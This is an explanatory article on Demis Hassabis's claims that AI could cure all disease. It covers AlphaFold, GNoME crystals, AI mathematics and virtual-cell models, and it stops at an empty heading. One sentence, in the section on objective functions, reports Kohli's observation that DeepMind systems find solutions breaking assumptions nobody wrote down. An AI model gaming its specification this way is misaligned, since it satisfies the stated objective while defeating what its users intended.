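# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on whether AI can speed up science despite the limits of experiment

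## What has Hassabis said about AI and the end of disease?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and who runs a drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs. Since April 2025 he has said that AI could help end all disease, perhaps within about ten years. He argues that most of the time in experimental science goes into searching for an answer, and that computers can take over much of that search, so experiments will mainly serve to check the result. The credibility of his forecast depends first on exactly what he is predicting, and his wording has changed from one occasion to the next.

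Hassabis studied computer science at Cambridge, took a doctorate in neuroscience and founded DeepMind with two friends in 2010. The laboratory became known for programs that learned to play games, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It then turned to biology. In 2021 Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs under Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper and with David Baker, a biochemist who designs new proteins. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day management of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports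 in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Jumper had by then left for Anthropic, a rival company.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body, and many drugs work by attaching to part of a protein's surface. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind the Nobel Prize, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Finding a single shape by experiment could take years in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples such as cells and chemicals. AlphaFold works in silico, meaning by computation, and DeepMind has used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

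### From faster drug design to the end of disease

In the months before he made the forecast, Hassabis spoke mostly about the speed of drug discovery. In his Nobel lecture of 8 December, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) offered AlphaFold as evidence that a new era of "digital biology" might be starting. According to his slides, Isomorphic aimed to "reimagine the drug discovery process from first principles with AI", which he hoped would shorten it from "years to months".

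Six weeks later, on 21 January 2025, he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he wanted to cut one stretch of drug development from years to months or weeks. That stretch runs from a target, the protein that a drug should act on, to a candidate drug ready to enter the clinic, so the saving he described would not extend to trials in people. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Folding Science* (2025), he proposed doing "the search part of biology" on computers, because the search is what takes the time. The wet lab or the clinical trial (a test of a treatment in people) would remain as the last step, since a model's prediction is "not always correct". If this worked in general, he thought, it "could save you 10x, 100x of the time and cost".

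He was less careful about the boundary in Cambridge that March. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he told students and alumni that a drug takes ten years on average to develop and costs billions of dollars, and asked why AI could not cut that to months and perhaps, one day, weeks. Ten years is roughly the figure people quote for the whole process of bringing a drug to market, including trials. A listener could easily have concluded that the trials would also shrink to months, but nothing in the Davos account supports that.

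The forecast became famous through 60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), which the American television network CBS aired on 20 April. Hassabis made three statements in it, and they differ a good deal in what they commit him to.

He began with drug design. He said it takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI could bring that down "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks" (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). (Here again, the ten-year figure is for development as a whole, not design alone.) He then expressed a hope without a date, quoted in VentureBeat (2025): "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". He gave a number of years only when the interviewer asked whether AI could end disease altogether. Business Today's *AI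 could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quotes his answer: "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so ..."

As the headline of that Business Today article shows, editors merged the scope of the question, the date from the reply and the confidence of the engineering claim into one forecast. The months-or-weeks estimate rested on AlphaFold, which had already produced a similar acceleration for protein shapes. The ten-year remark was a short reply to a sweeping question, qualified by "maybe" and "or so". Even CBS News dropped the "or so" when it paraphrased the answer. By November, *Google DeepMind founder says AI could cure all disease by 2035* (Griffin, 2025) had turned the estimate into a calendar year. Still, the journalists did not invent the claim, since Hassabis, when asked about the end of disease, said he saw no reason why it should not come within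 a decade or so.

Since then he has alternated between the narrow claim and the broad one. In September 2025 he put a nearer date on the narrow one, telling Bloomberg Television that "in the next couple of years" he would like to see the time to discover a medicine fall from years to months. Anybody can check around the end of 2027 whether that wish has come true. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) also mentioned the "astronomical failure rate" of the search for new medicines, which greater speed alone does not reduce. Early in 2026 he said in an interview with Fortune (2026) that moving drug discovery from wet labs to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". A year earlier in Davos he had spoken of ten or a hundred times, but efficiency may not mean the same as time and cost, so the two figures are hard to compare.

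At Google's developer conference in 2026, he repeated the broad claim, again without a date. He said the company hoped to rethink drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", as quoted in FeedBagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"*. In his August message to staff, he described a more modest goal of helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer".

In October, 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis thinks nothing would do more to win ordinary people over than AI that actually cures serious diseases. The article, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, covered his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. In November, he spoke with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the podcast *Masters of Scale*. He described the purpose of his work on AI as advancing science, medicine and human health, according to 新浪网's summary of the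 conversation, *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026).

### What "cure all disease" can mean

Much of the disagreement over the forecast arises because "cure all disease" can mean at least three things. It might mean that scientists have a general platform for designing drugs, a set of computer models that could produce a good candidate for almost any disease. It might mean that every disease has a treatment that has passed its trials and won regulatory approval. Or it might mean, literally, that people who fall ill get well.

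These are far apart. A company could finish the platform and still have no approved drug for years. An approved treatment may also fall well short of a cure. For example, insulin keeps people with type 1 diabetes alive but does not cure them. And a cure does not help patients who cannot get it, which is why Griffin, though enthusiastic about the science, called access "a different matter".

When asked to explain his claims, Hassabis defends the idea of a platform made up of many AI models. The clearest example is a 2026 interview with Two Minute Papers, a YouTube channel about AI research, in which the host brought up his April 2025 forecast. According to Summify's summary, *DeepMind's Insane AI Breakthroughs With CEO Demis Hassabis*, he envisions many models, each as much of an advance as AlphaFold was. Each would cover a different step: how proteins interact, how a molecule binds to them,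 how the body absorbs a drug and whether the drug is toxic. Together, they would form a platform that researchers could apply to nearly any disease.

He compared this with AlphaFold's own history. Once the system was accurate enough for one protein, DeepMind could run it on all 200 million. The comparison explains why he is willing to say "all" where most drug developers would name a disease. It fits the platform well but the other two meanings badly, because a predicted protein shape is useful as soon as the computer produces it, while a designed drug still has to be tested in people. In the same interview, Hassabis accepted that clinical trials would still take substantial time, although he said AI might shorten them by helping to choose patients and doses. He expected a large change in human health in ten to twenty years, which is longer than the "next decade or so" of 60 Minutes. The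 ten-to-twenty-year figure deserves some caution because it comes from a summary, not a transcript.

A transcript exists for the interview with Hassabis in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026), which appeared in June. Hassabis was asked whether doctors would have to trust a cure that no human could understand. He replied that they would not have to take it on trust, because "you would need to test it in clinical trials". He said that "the searching to find the needle in the haystack" takes the time and much of the cost. Nickson pointed out to his viewers that if AI cuts the search to weeks and validation still takes ten years, the cure is still ten years away.

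That objection matters little for the platform, which can be finished without an approved drug. It is a serious problem for the forecast of approved treatments for every disease by 2035, because the drugs would have to be succeeding in trials well before then. In these interviews, Hassabis has neither argued for that stronger forecast nor disowned it. When Nickson reminded him that he thought it possible to cure all disease in ten years, he answered the other half of the question, about commercial pressure on research, and did not dispute the ten-year figure.

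### The forecast of human-level AI

Besides his forecast about disease, Hassabis makes one about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He defines it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings that Versolexis transcribed. According to 程, in February 2026 he proposed testing for AGI by giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out for itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

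His predicted date for AGI has moved closer. In April 2025 he told 60 Minutes that it was five to ten years away, so 2030 at the earliest. By June 2026 he was saying about 2030, plus or minus a year, and telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", his term for the era that AGI will begin. In the October interview he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

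For the platform, Hassabis's forecast about disease does not seem to depend on his forecast about AGI. In Davos he described AlphaFold and its relatives as "bespoke models", which borrow the principles of general AI systems but serve one scientific domain each. AlphaFold reached its decisive accuracy in 2020, when nobody thought AGI had arrived. Over roughly the same period in which his estimate for AGI fell from between five and ten years to two or three, his estimate for disease stayed the same or, if the Two Minute Papers summary is right, grew longer. If he had believed that cures depended mainly on AGI, one would expect the two estimates to move together.

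The word "all" is harder to defend, because a drug-design model needs a target, and for many diseases biologists do not know the right one. In the telephone call after his prize (Nobel Prize, *Demis Hassabis*, 2024), Hassabis said that AI systems could not work out "what the right question is to ask", and that hypotheses had to come from human scientists. He repeated the point to CBS six months later. If that remained true, the platform could be used only on diseases that people understood well enough to give it a target, and human biologists would first have to find targets for the rest. An AI that could form such hypotheses itself would come much closer to what Hassabis means by AGI.

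## Why does he think AI can take over much of the searching done by experiment?

Hassabis expects AI to help more with some scientific questions than others. He looks for problems whose solutions would matter a great deal and that have a form his methods can handle. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, he pictures all knowledge as a tree and uses the term "root-node problems" for those whose solutions would open whole new branches of research. Protein folding, which AlphaFold tackled, was one of them because solving it opened up work on drugs and disease. He puts fusion energy, weather, new materials and basic mathematics in the same class. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads science research at Google DeepMind, is more selective. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli,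 2026), he looks for bottlenecks that most scientists expect to resist traditional methods for another decade.

Not every important problem is suited to AI, so Hassabis also sets three conditions. The problem must come down to a search through far too many combinations to try one by one. There must be enough data for a program to learn how those combinations are laid out, or a simulator that can generate more data. And there must be a clear objective function, a number for the search to maximize or minimize.

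He took these conditions from games. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, its rules act as a perfect simulator, and the objective is to win. In his Cambridge lecture of March 2025, Hassabis described how DeepMind's Go programs taught themselves. A program that knows only the rules plays about 100,000 games against itself, at random. DeepMind uses those games to train a new version, which predicts the likely moves in any position and the likely winner. If the new version wins at least 55 per cent of its games against the old one, it replaces it and plays the next batch. After 17 or 18 rounds, within about a day, the program is stronger than the world champion. During a game, the program uses these predictions to focus on a few promising lines of play and ignore nearly all the others.

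Hassabis then suggested replacing the Go positions with chemical compounds and searching for the best molecule in the same way. But somebody usually has to make a molecule and measure what it does to find out how good it is, whereas a Go program can compute who has won.

### How AlphaFold narrowed the search

An average protein could take roughly 10^300 different shapes. A computer that had checked a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30, a negligible fraction. Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this puzzle in the 1960s, and Hassabis found it encouraging because a protein that folds so fast cannot be trying shapes at random. The usual explanation is that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. A program that learned how energy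 varies with shape could skip most of the possibilities too.

AlphaFold needed examples to learn it. Over several decades, structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures by experiment (Hassabis put the number at 170,000 in his Nobel lecture). A single structure could take a doctoral student four or five years. Hassabis told Manyika that the structures were "just about enough data".

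DeepMind expanded the training data by having an early version of the system predict many more structures and rate its confidence in each, then adding the predictions it rated highly. Hassabis described this method, and the main constraints on the search, in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*.

AlphaFold first lines up a new protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit the other. Each such pair rules out a vast number of shapes in which the two positions lie far apart. Chemistry rules out many more, because the bonds between atoms can only sit at certain angles. For the rest, the network relies on patterns it learned from the measured structures. It starts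 with a crumpled ball of amino acids and revises it over 192 steps into a finished shape. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists can see which parts of the prediction to trust.

AlphaFold works on one shape and keeps correcting it, which is not quite a search like AlphaGo's comparison of many lines of play before each move. Most of the searching happens during training, which DeepMind does once and then reuses for every protein. Hassabis calls this "precompute", and it is why a prediction takes seconds.

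Teams test their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect around 100 structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and teams predict them from the amino acid sequences alone. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed correctly. Hassabis says that the winning score had been stuck at about 60 for a decade, and that experimentalists had told him they needed about 90, which means an average error smaller than the width of an atom. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 but fell well short of 90. DeepMind redesigned it from scratch, and for the first six months to a year the new version did worse than the old one. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy, with an average error below one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and the organisers declared the problem solved.

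DeepMind then needed only about a year to make its 200 million predictions. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) estimate that finding the same structures by experiment would have taken roughly a billion years of doctoral research. The arithmetic is right, at four or five years per protein, but nobody would have done most of those experiments, so the figure is a better measure of how much AlphaFold produced than of how much work it saved.

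### What AlphaFold still needed from the laboratory

AlphaFold could make so many predictions only because biologists had already done so many experiments. For every structure they had measured, it predicted about 1,300 more. Judging those predictions also required experiments. Hassabis gives free energy as an example of an objective function in nature, but Kohli names a different goal for protein folding, atomic-level accuracy, and only a measured structure can show whether a prediction has reached it.

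The predictions are also mostly static, while proteins in a cell change shape as they work. Hassabis calls the output of AlphaFold 2 a "static snapshot". AlphaFold 3 also predicts how molecules fit together in pairs, a step towards his simulated cell, but Kohli lists how proteins move and what they do among the questions still open. Some proteins have no single correct shape for a system to predict. Hassabis told Scientific American that about 30 per cent of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus may be disordered, "sort of floppy strings", and that many of them play a part in diseases of the nervous system.

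AlphaFold and experiment can also work together. Several groups used AlphaFold to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what passes in and out of a cell's nucleus. Their evidence came from electron microscope images, but they could not make out every part, so they filled the gaps with AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold therefore took over a large part of the search for the structure.

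### Can ordinary computers learn most of nature?

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis generalized well beyond AlphaFold, conjecturing that a learning program on a classical computer could efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. A classical computer is an ordinary one, unlike a quantum computer, which exploits the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale. He reasons that whatever lasts in nature, whether a cell, a mountain or a planet's orbit, has settled into a stable structure that a neural network should be able to learn. His best evidence is that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins closely without a quantum simulation, which might have seemed necessary because proteins obey quantum mechanics. He was more careful with Manyika, saying that "maybe in the limit most natural systems" could be simulated or learned, and that some problems probably still need a quantum computer.

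The conjecture has held up well for proteins, with the exceptions above. It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond them, because proteins may be an unusually easy case. Evolution has kept the ones that fold reliably, while a random chain of amino acids usually won't settle into any stable shape. Evolution had therefore removed many of the hard cases before AlphaFold was trained, but it has not filtered the molecules that chemists invent.

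Even where nature has a learnable structure, people have to measure it often enough for a program to find it. "Efficiently" in the conjecture refers to computing time. The conjecture doesn't limit how many experiments the program needs to learn from, and those could take decades. For protein folding, generations of biologists had stored the same kind of result in the same format in an archive, and few other parts of biology have anything like it.

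The lack of a clear objective function may be a worse obstacle. Hassabis proposes one for drug molecules, which is that they should bind to their target and to nothing else. Chemists can measure binding, but they have no single measure of a patient's health, since a drug may help one organ and harm another, and how much harm is acceptable depends on the patient. Kohli describes a related "specification problem". Scientists who work with DeepMind's newer AI systems have to define their question very precisely, because otherwise the system tends to find a solution that breaks an assumption they never wrote down. A more powerful search makes this worse because it is better at finding such solutions.

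### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics fits the three conditions very well. The possible sequences of steps in a proof are endless, but a computer can check whether a given sequence is valid if it is written in Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof system trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, and it trained further on each proof that passed the check. The checker gave AlphaProof both its data and its objective function. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five.

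By the end of 2026 DeepMind's systems had moved from school contests to research. On 2 December the company published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, as reported in Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can factorise in more than one way. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but if one adds the square root of −5 to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. An object called the class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorisation. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups across a family of such systems, the imaginary quadratic fields.

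One of their predictions is about the elements of a class group that cancel out when combined with themselves p times, where p is an odd prime. They expected the average number of these elements to be exactly 2 for every such p. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for p = 3 in 1971. For p = 5, mathematicians could not even show that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), and the best estimate had not improved since 2000. DeepMind's proof settles this case. A team of AI agents called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found and developed the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind says it checked the main theorems in Lean, but it had not published the code as of 3 December. The prediction remains unproved for larger primes. A second paper from the same project proves,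 among other things, that the class number (the size of the class group) is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

This strongly supports the idea that AI can search for solutions to problems that people have been stuck on for decades. But mathematicians don't have to wait for a reaction to finish or a patient to recover, so it is only weak evidence that AI can speed up experimental science.

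### New crystals, where somebody has to make them

Materials science is a better test of what Hassabis expects for medicine, because a predicted material has little value until somebody makes it. In 2023 DeepMind announced results from GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms will form stable crystals. It learned from about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 of them found by experiment and the rest by conventional computation. Physicists can calculate a crystal's energy from quantum theory, but the calculation is too slow to run on millions of candidates, so GNoME learned to approximate it. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that it considered stable. Kohli says the result equals eight hundred years of scientific progress.

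Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, examined samples of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They called the method promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten of the supposedly stable crystals at random and matched every one to a structure type already in the standard database of known crystals. More than a tenth of the 380,000 crystals contained highly radioactive elements, some so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

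Their main objection is to the objective function. GNoME may well have found what DeepMind asked for, which was crystals with low energy. But the underlying calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, where every atom has a fixed place, and low energy there is a poor guide to whether somebody can make the crystal. Chemists make most crystals in hot furnaces, where similar atoms swap places at random. One entry puts terbium and samarium in separate, orderly positions, although the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix, making the "new" crystal a variant of a familiar one. The same mistake seems to affect much of the list. Its four most common types of symmetry, which account for about 34 per cent of the entries, all lack a central point of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the database of known crystals, only one lacks such a point, and it accounts for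 1 per cent.

A DeepMind spokesperson stood by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reported. According to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, critics were calling for the paper's retraction two years after publication, saying that many of the crystals were duplicates. Kohli still cites the figure of 2.2 million new materials, but adds that laboratories must make and test the most promising ones.

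Robots can do some of that work. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the automated A-Lab mixes and heats chemicals, then uses X-rays to identify what it has made. In 2023, its team reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. As Helix (2026) recounts, other chemists objected that people had made some of them before, and the team responded by disputing the meaning of "novelty". Automation sped up production, but chemists still had to work out what the robot had made.

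Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*, said that Google DeepMind would set up its own automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots directed by Gemini would make and measure hundreds of materials a day. Fortune (2025) reported that one aim is to find better superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. At 300 materials a day, the robots would need about three and a half years to try each of GNoME's 380,000 candidates once.

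As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement that the laboratory had opened. DeepMind has already tried some of the software such a laboratory would need. In August, Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reported that DeepMind's Co-Scientist system, which previously only proposed hypotheses, could now plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment. DeepMind tested it on the synthesis of new materials, among other tasks, and confirmed the results by experiment.

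## Could a simulated cell stand in for the laboratory?

For more than twenty years Hassabis has wanted to build a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a real cell would respond to a change such as a drug or a disabled gene. Researchers could try thousands of changes on the model and test only the promising ones in the laboratory. In his conversation with Manyika, he said the laboratory would then be "saved for the validation step and the grounding of the results".

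Hassabis has given very different figures for how much time a virtual cell would save. In 2025 he spoke of perhaps a hundredfold speed-up, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Lifeboat Foundation's *Inside Google DeepMind's Bold Vision for 'Virtual Cell'* (2025) reports a millionfold speed-up. Both figures are hopes, since nobody has a complete virtual cell on which to test them.

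Exploration and validation are also harder to separate than the plan suggests. The laboratory will catch the mistake if the model recommends a drug that doesn't work, but nobody will learn of the error if the model rejects a good drug, because that drug won't be tested. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to keep testing some of the drugs the model rejects, so they would still be using the laboratory for exploration.

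### From one protein to a whole cell

Hassabis plans to work up to a simulated cell in steps. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic announced in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with another protein, with DNA or RNA, or with a ligand (a small molecule such as a drug). It starts from a random cloud of atoms and gradually moves them into a plausible arrangement, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. A chemist can use the result to see where a drug might sit on its target. But the prediction doesn't show how often the two molecules meet in a cell or what happens after they do.

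His next step would be to model a pathway, which would add those consequences. In a pathway, one molecule acts on another, which acts on a third, and the last may switch off the first. Hassabis mentions the TOR pathway, which helps control cell growth and plays a part in cancer. After that, he would model a yeast cell, with about 6,000 genes and all its pathways running at once. He likes yeast because biologists understand it well and a single cell is a complete organism. Later he would model an organelle (a working part of a cell) from a more complex organism, and eventually a whole organism.

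DeepMind has not strictly followed that order. In April 2026 Hassabis told the start-up investor Y Combinator that DeepMind's scientists were beginning with a cell nucleus (transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, 2026). A nucleus is relatively self-contained, so modellers can approximate what goes in and out and concentrate on the inside.

Simulating even a nucleus is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. AlphaFold had to find one stable shape, but a simulated cell would have to follow reactions among a great many molecules that never settle into a final state. Some of these reactions take milliseconds and others take hours, so Hassabis suggests linking several simulations, each running at its own speed. He hopes they could treat whole proteins as the smallest units, because following every atom would take far too much computing.

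Lack of data may be the biggest obstacle. Biologists have no record of what molecules do inside living cells comparable to the archive used to train AlphaFold. Microscopes can show a cell in nanometre detail, but Hassabis says he knows of no technique that can do this with a living cell. He thinks that if one existed, DeepMind could treat the cell as "a vision problem, which we would know how to solve". The alternative is a better simulator trained on data, which would also require measurements.

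His estimate of the time needed has not shrunk. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes him in November 2024 as saying that a virtual cell was "maybe ten years away". The Lifeboat Foundation article from February 2025 reports that he suggested five years. By April 2026 he was back to about ten, or roughly 2036. His ten-year forecast about disease ends a year earlier, so drugs that met it would have to come from more limited models.

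Hassabis says he has been talking about virtual cells for 30 years with Paul Nurse, the geneticist he calls his mentor in biology. Nurse shared a Nobel Prize in 2001 for work on how cells control their division, much of it done in yeast. Hassabis mentioned their long conversation on 26 May 2026 at the Royal Society in London, during a discussion titled *The Future of Science With AI*. According to the transcript, *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), Nurse replied, "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon."

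Nurse, who advises Isomorphic, was enthusiastic about what AI already does for his laboratory. Image analysis that used to take days now takes minutes, and AlphaFold lets his group test hypotheses quickly. He worried that biologists have not collected much of their data in a uniform way, so somebody has to find ways to connect different kinds of measurements.

### The cell that biologists built by hand

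In 2012, a team from Stanford University and the J. Craig Venter Institute built a virtual cell of sorts by simulating *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only about 525 genes, from birth to division. According to Freethink's *AI's next frontier*, the team drew on more than 900 papers, books and databases to build 28 modules, each with its own equations and rules. One module might copy DNA and another break down nutrients. The modules ran separately for one simulated second, then pooled their results before the next. A full run took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium needs to divide.

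Researchers could disable a gene in the model to see what happened. Its predictions usually matched experiments, and the mismatches tended to involve genes that biologists understood poorly. In those cases the model helped researchers choose the next experiment. But it contained only what people had already worked out and written down, so to improve it, researchers had to read more and add more rules. Building such a model for yeast, which has more than ten times as many genes, would be very hard, and human cells would be harder still. Models that learn from data are attractive mainly because researchers don't have to write all those rules by hand.

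### How well do learned models predict a cell's response?

Most of the learned models attempt something narrower than simulating a cell. They do perturbation prediction, which means forecasting how a cell's gene activity changes when somebody alters a gene or adds a drug. Suppose that gene X has an activity of 5, on a logarithmic scale, in untreated cells. Activating gene A raises it to 7, and activating gene B raises it to 6. What happens if an experimenter activates both? The simplest guess adds the two effects to the starting level:

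5 + (7 − 5) + (6 − 5) = 8

If the measured value is 6.5, the genes partly offset each other, which biologists call buffering. If it is 10, they reinforce each other, which is called synergy. Anyone can add up the separate effects, so a model is useful when it predicts how the measured value will differ from that sum.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with this addition and other deliberately crude rules. Five were foundation models, large networks first trained on gene activity from huge numbers of cells. The first dataset came from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested their predictions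 for the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured how far each prediction was from the real activity of the 1,000 most active genes.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the addition rule, which used no data on pairs. The team found 5,035 cases, out of a possible 124,000, in which addition did not explain the effect of a pair of genes. No model identified these cases better than a rule that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had activated.

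The team then used three other datasets to ask about genes that the models had never seen altered. Addition cannot help there, so the simplest rule was to predict the average response to all the alterations in the training data. A slightly better one was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Here Y is the table of gene activities and b is the average response. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each altered gene with ten more, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights that the model fits to the data. None of the deep models consistently beat either rule. The most accurate method was the linear model with P taken from a separate dataset of perturbation experiments. Learning from unperturbed cells helped only a little. This may be the paper's most important result for Hassabis's plan, because it suggests that a model learns to predict interventions mainly from experiments in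 which people have carried them out.

Other groups reported similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, rules based on average effects did about as well as three established methods.

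### Are the tests at fault?

Some researchers reply that these comparisons give high scores for the wrong thing. Altering almost any gene may push cells in a similar direction, for example by putting them under stress. A rule that predicts the average response then scores well without any information about the altered gene. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) gives a way to check for this by comparing the direction of each response with that of the average response, using a measure called cosine similarity. A result near 1 means that all the alterations do nearly the same thing, and a result near 0 means that each has its own effect.

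*AmbiModBench* (2026) tests the scoring methods themselves. It blends the average response with a real measured response, raises the share of the real one, and checks how much each score improves. Two of the scores ignore which gene each change belongs to, so a model could assign the right changes to the wrong genes without lowering its score.

The data are also inconsistent. David Burke, chief technology officer of the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, told Freethink that datasets from different laboratories agree only about 75 per cent of the time. He put the accuracy of Arc's own model, STATE, at 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of perturbation, and thought 75 per cent would be enough for biologists to start relying on it without an experiment. That seems optimistic, since a model can match the overall level of agreement between laboratories and still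 be wrong about the gene that matters.

Better scoring shows some advantages of deep learning, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". But finer measures also reveal failures that the older ones missed. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, tested six prediction models and three baselines on data from seven studies. When predicting the responses of unfamiliar blood donors, all nine achieved a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and real changes. Yet their lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the real lists by only about 35 per cent. When two genes were altered, the overlap stayed below 20 per cent, even if the training data included alterations of both genes.

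The models had a different weakness when predicting the effects of drugs. For compounds absent from the training data, two of the models got the direction of change right about 81 per cent of the time but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. A linear baseline came closest on size but got the direction right only 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Complex models did not consistently beat simple ones, and the ranking changed with the measure.

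This evidence shows that the available models are far from taking over exploration in general. It doesn't test the simulation Hassabis has in mind, which would follow molecules and their interactions over time.

### Two suggestions that reached the laboratory

A model with a modest average score can still produce a good lead. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Yale University announced one found with C2S-Scale, a language model that reads a cell as a "sentence" of gene names ordered from most to least active. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours easier for the immune system to recognise by increasing antigen presentation, the display of protein fragments on a cell's surface. They wanted this effect only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present.

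C2S-Scale simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal. It predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would have a strong effect with interferon and almost none without it. The team then tested the prediction in human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, low-dose interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together raised it by about 50 per cent.

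This is close to the division of labour that Hassabis describes, and the prediction was specific enough that an experiment could have proved it wrong. But the experiment measured a marker on cells in a dish, not whether immune cells would destroy a tumour, let alone whether a patient would benefit. One success also does not show how many of the model's other suggestions would have failed.

DeepMind's AI co-scientist, the subject of a 2026 paper in *Nature*, uses several AI agents based on Gemini to read the literature and to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It does not model a cell. In one test, researchers asked it for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which suggestions to pursue, and several of the compounds, including an experimental one called KIRA6, inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Those experiments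 could not establish whether the compounds would be safe or effective in people.

In another test, the co-scientist proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses. A group at Imperial College London had already reached that answer by experiment but had not published it. The match is impressive, although much of the groundwork was in print and the group had explored the question in the laboratory first.

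### Why a virtual cell needs more experiments

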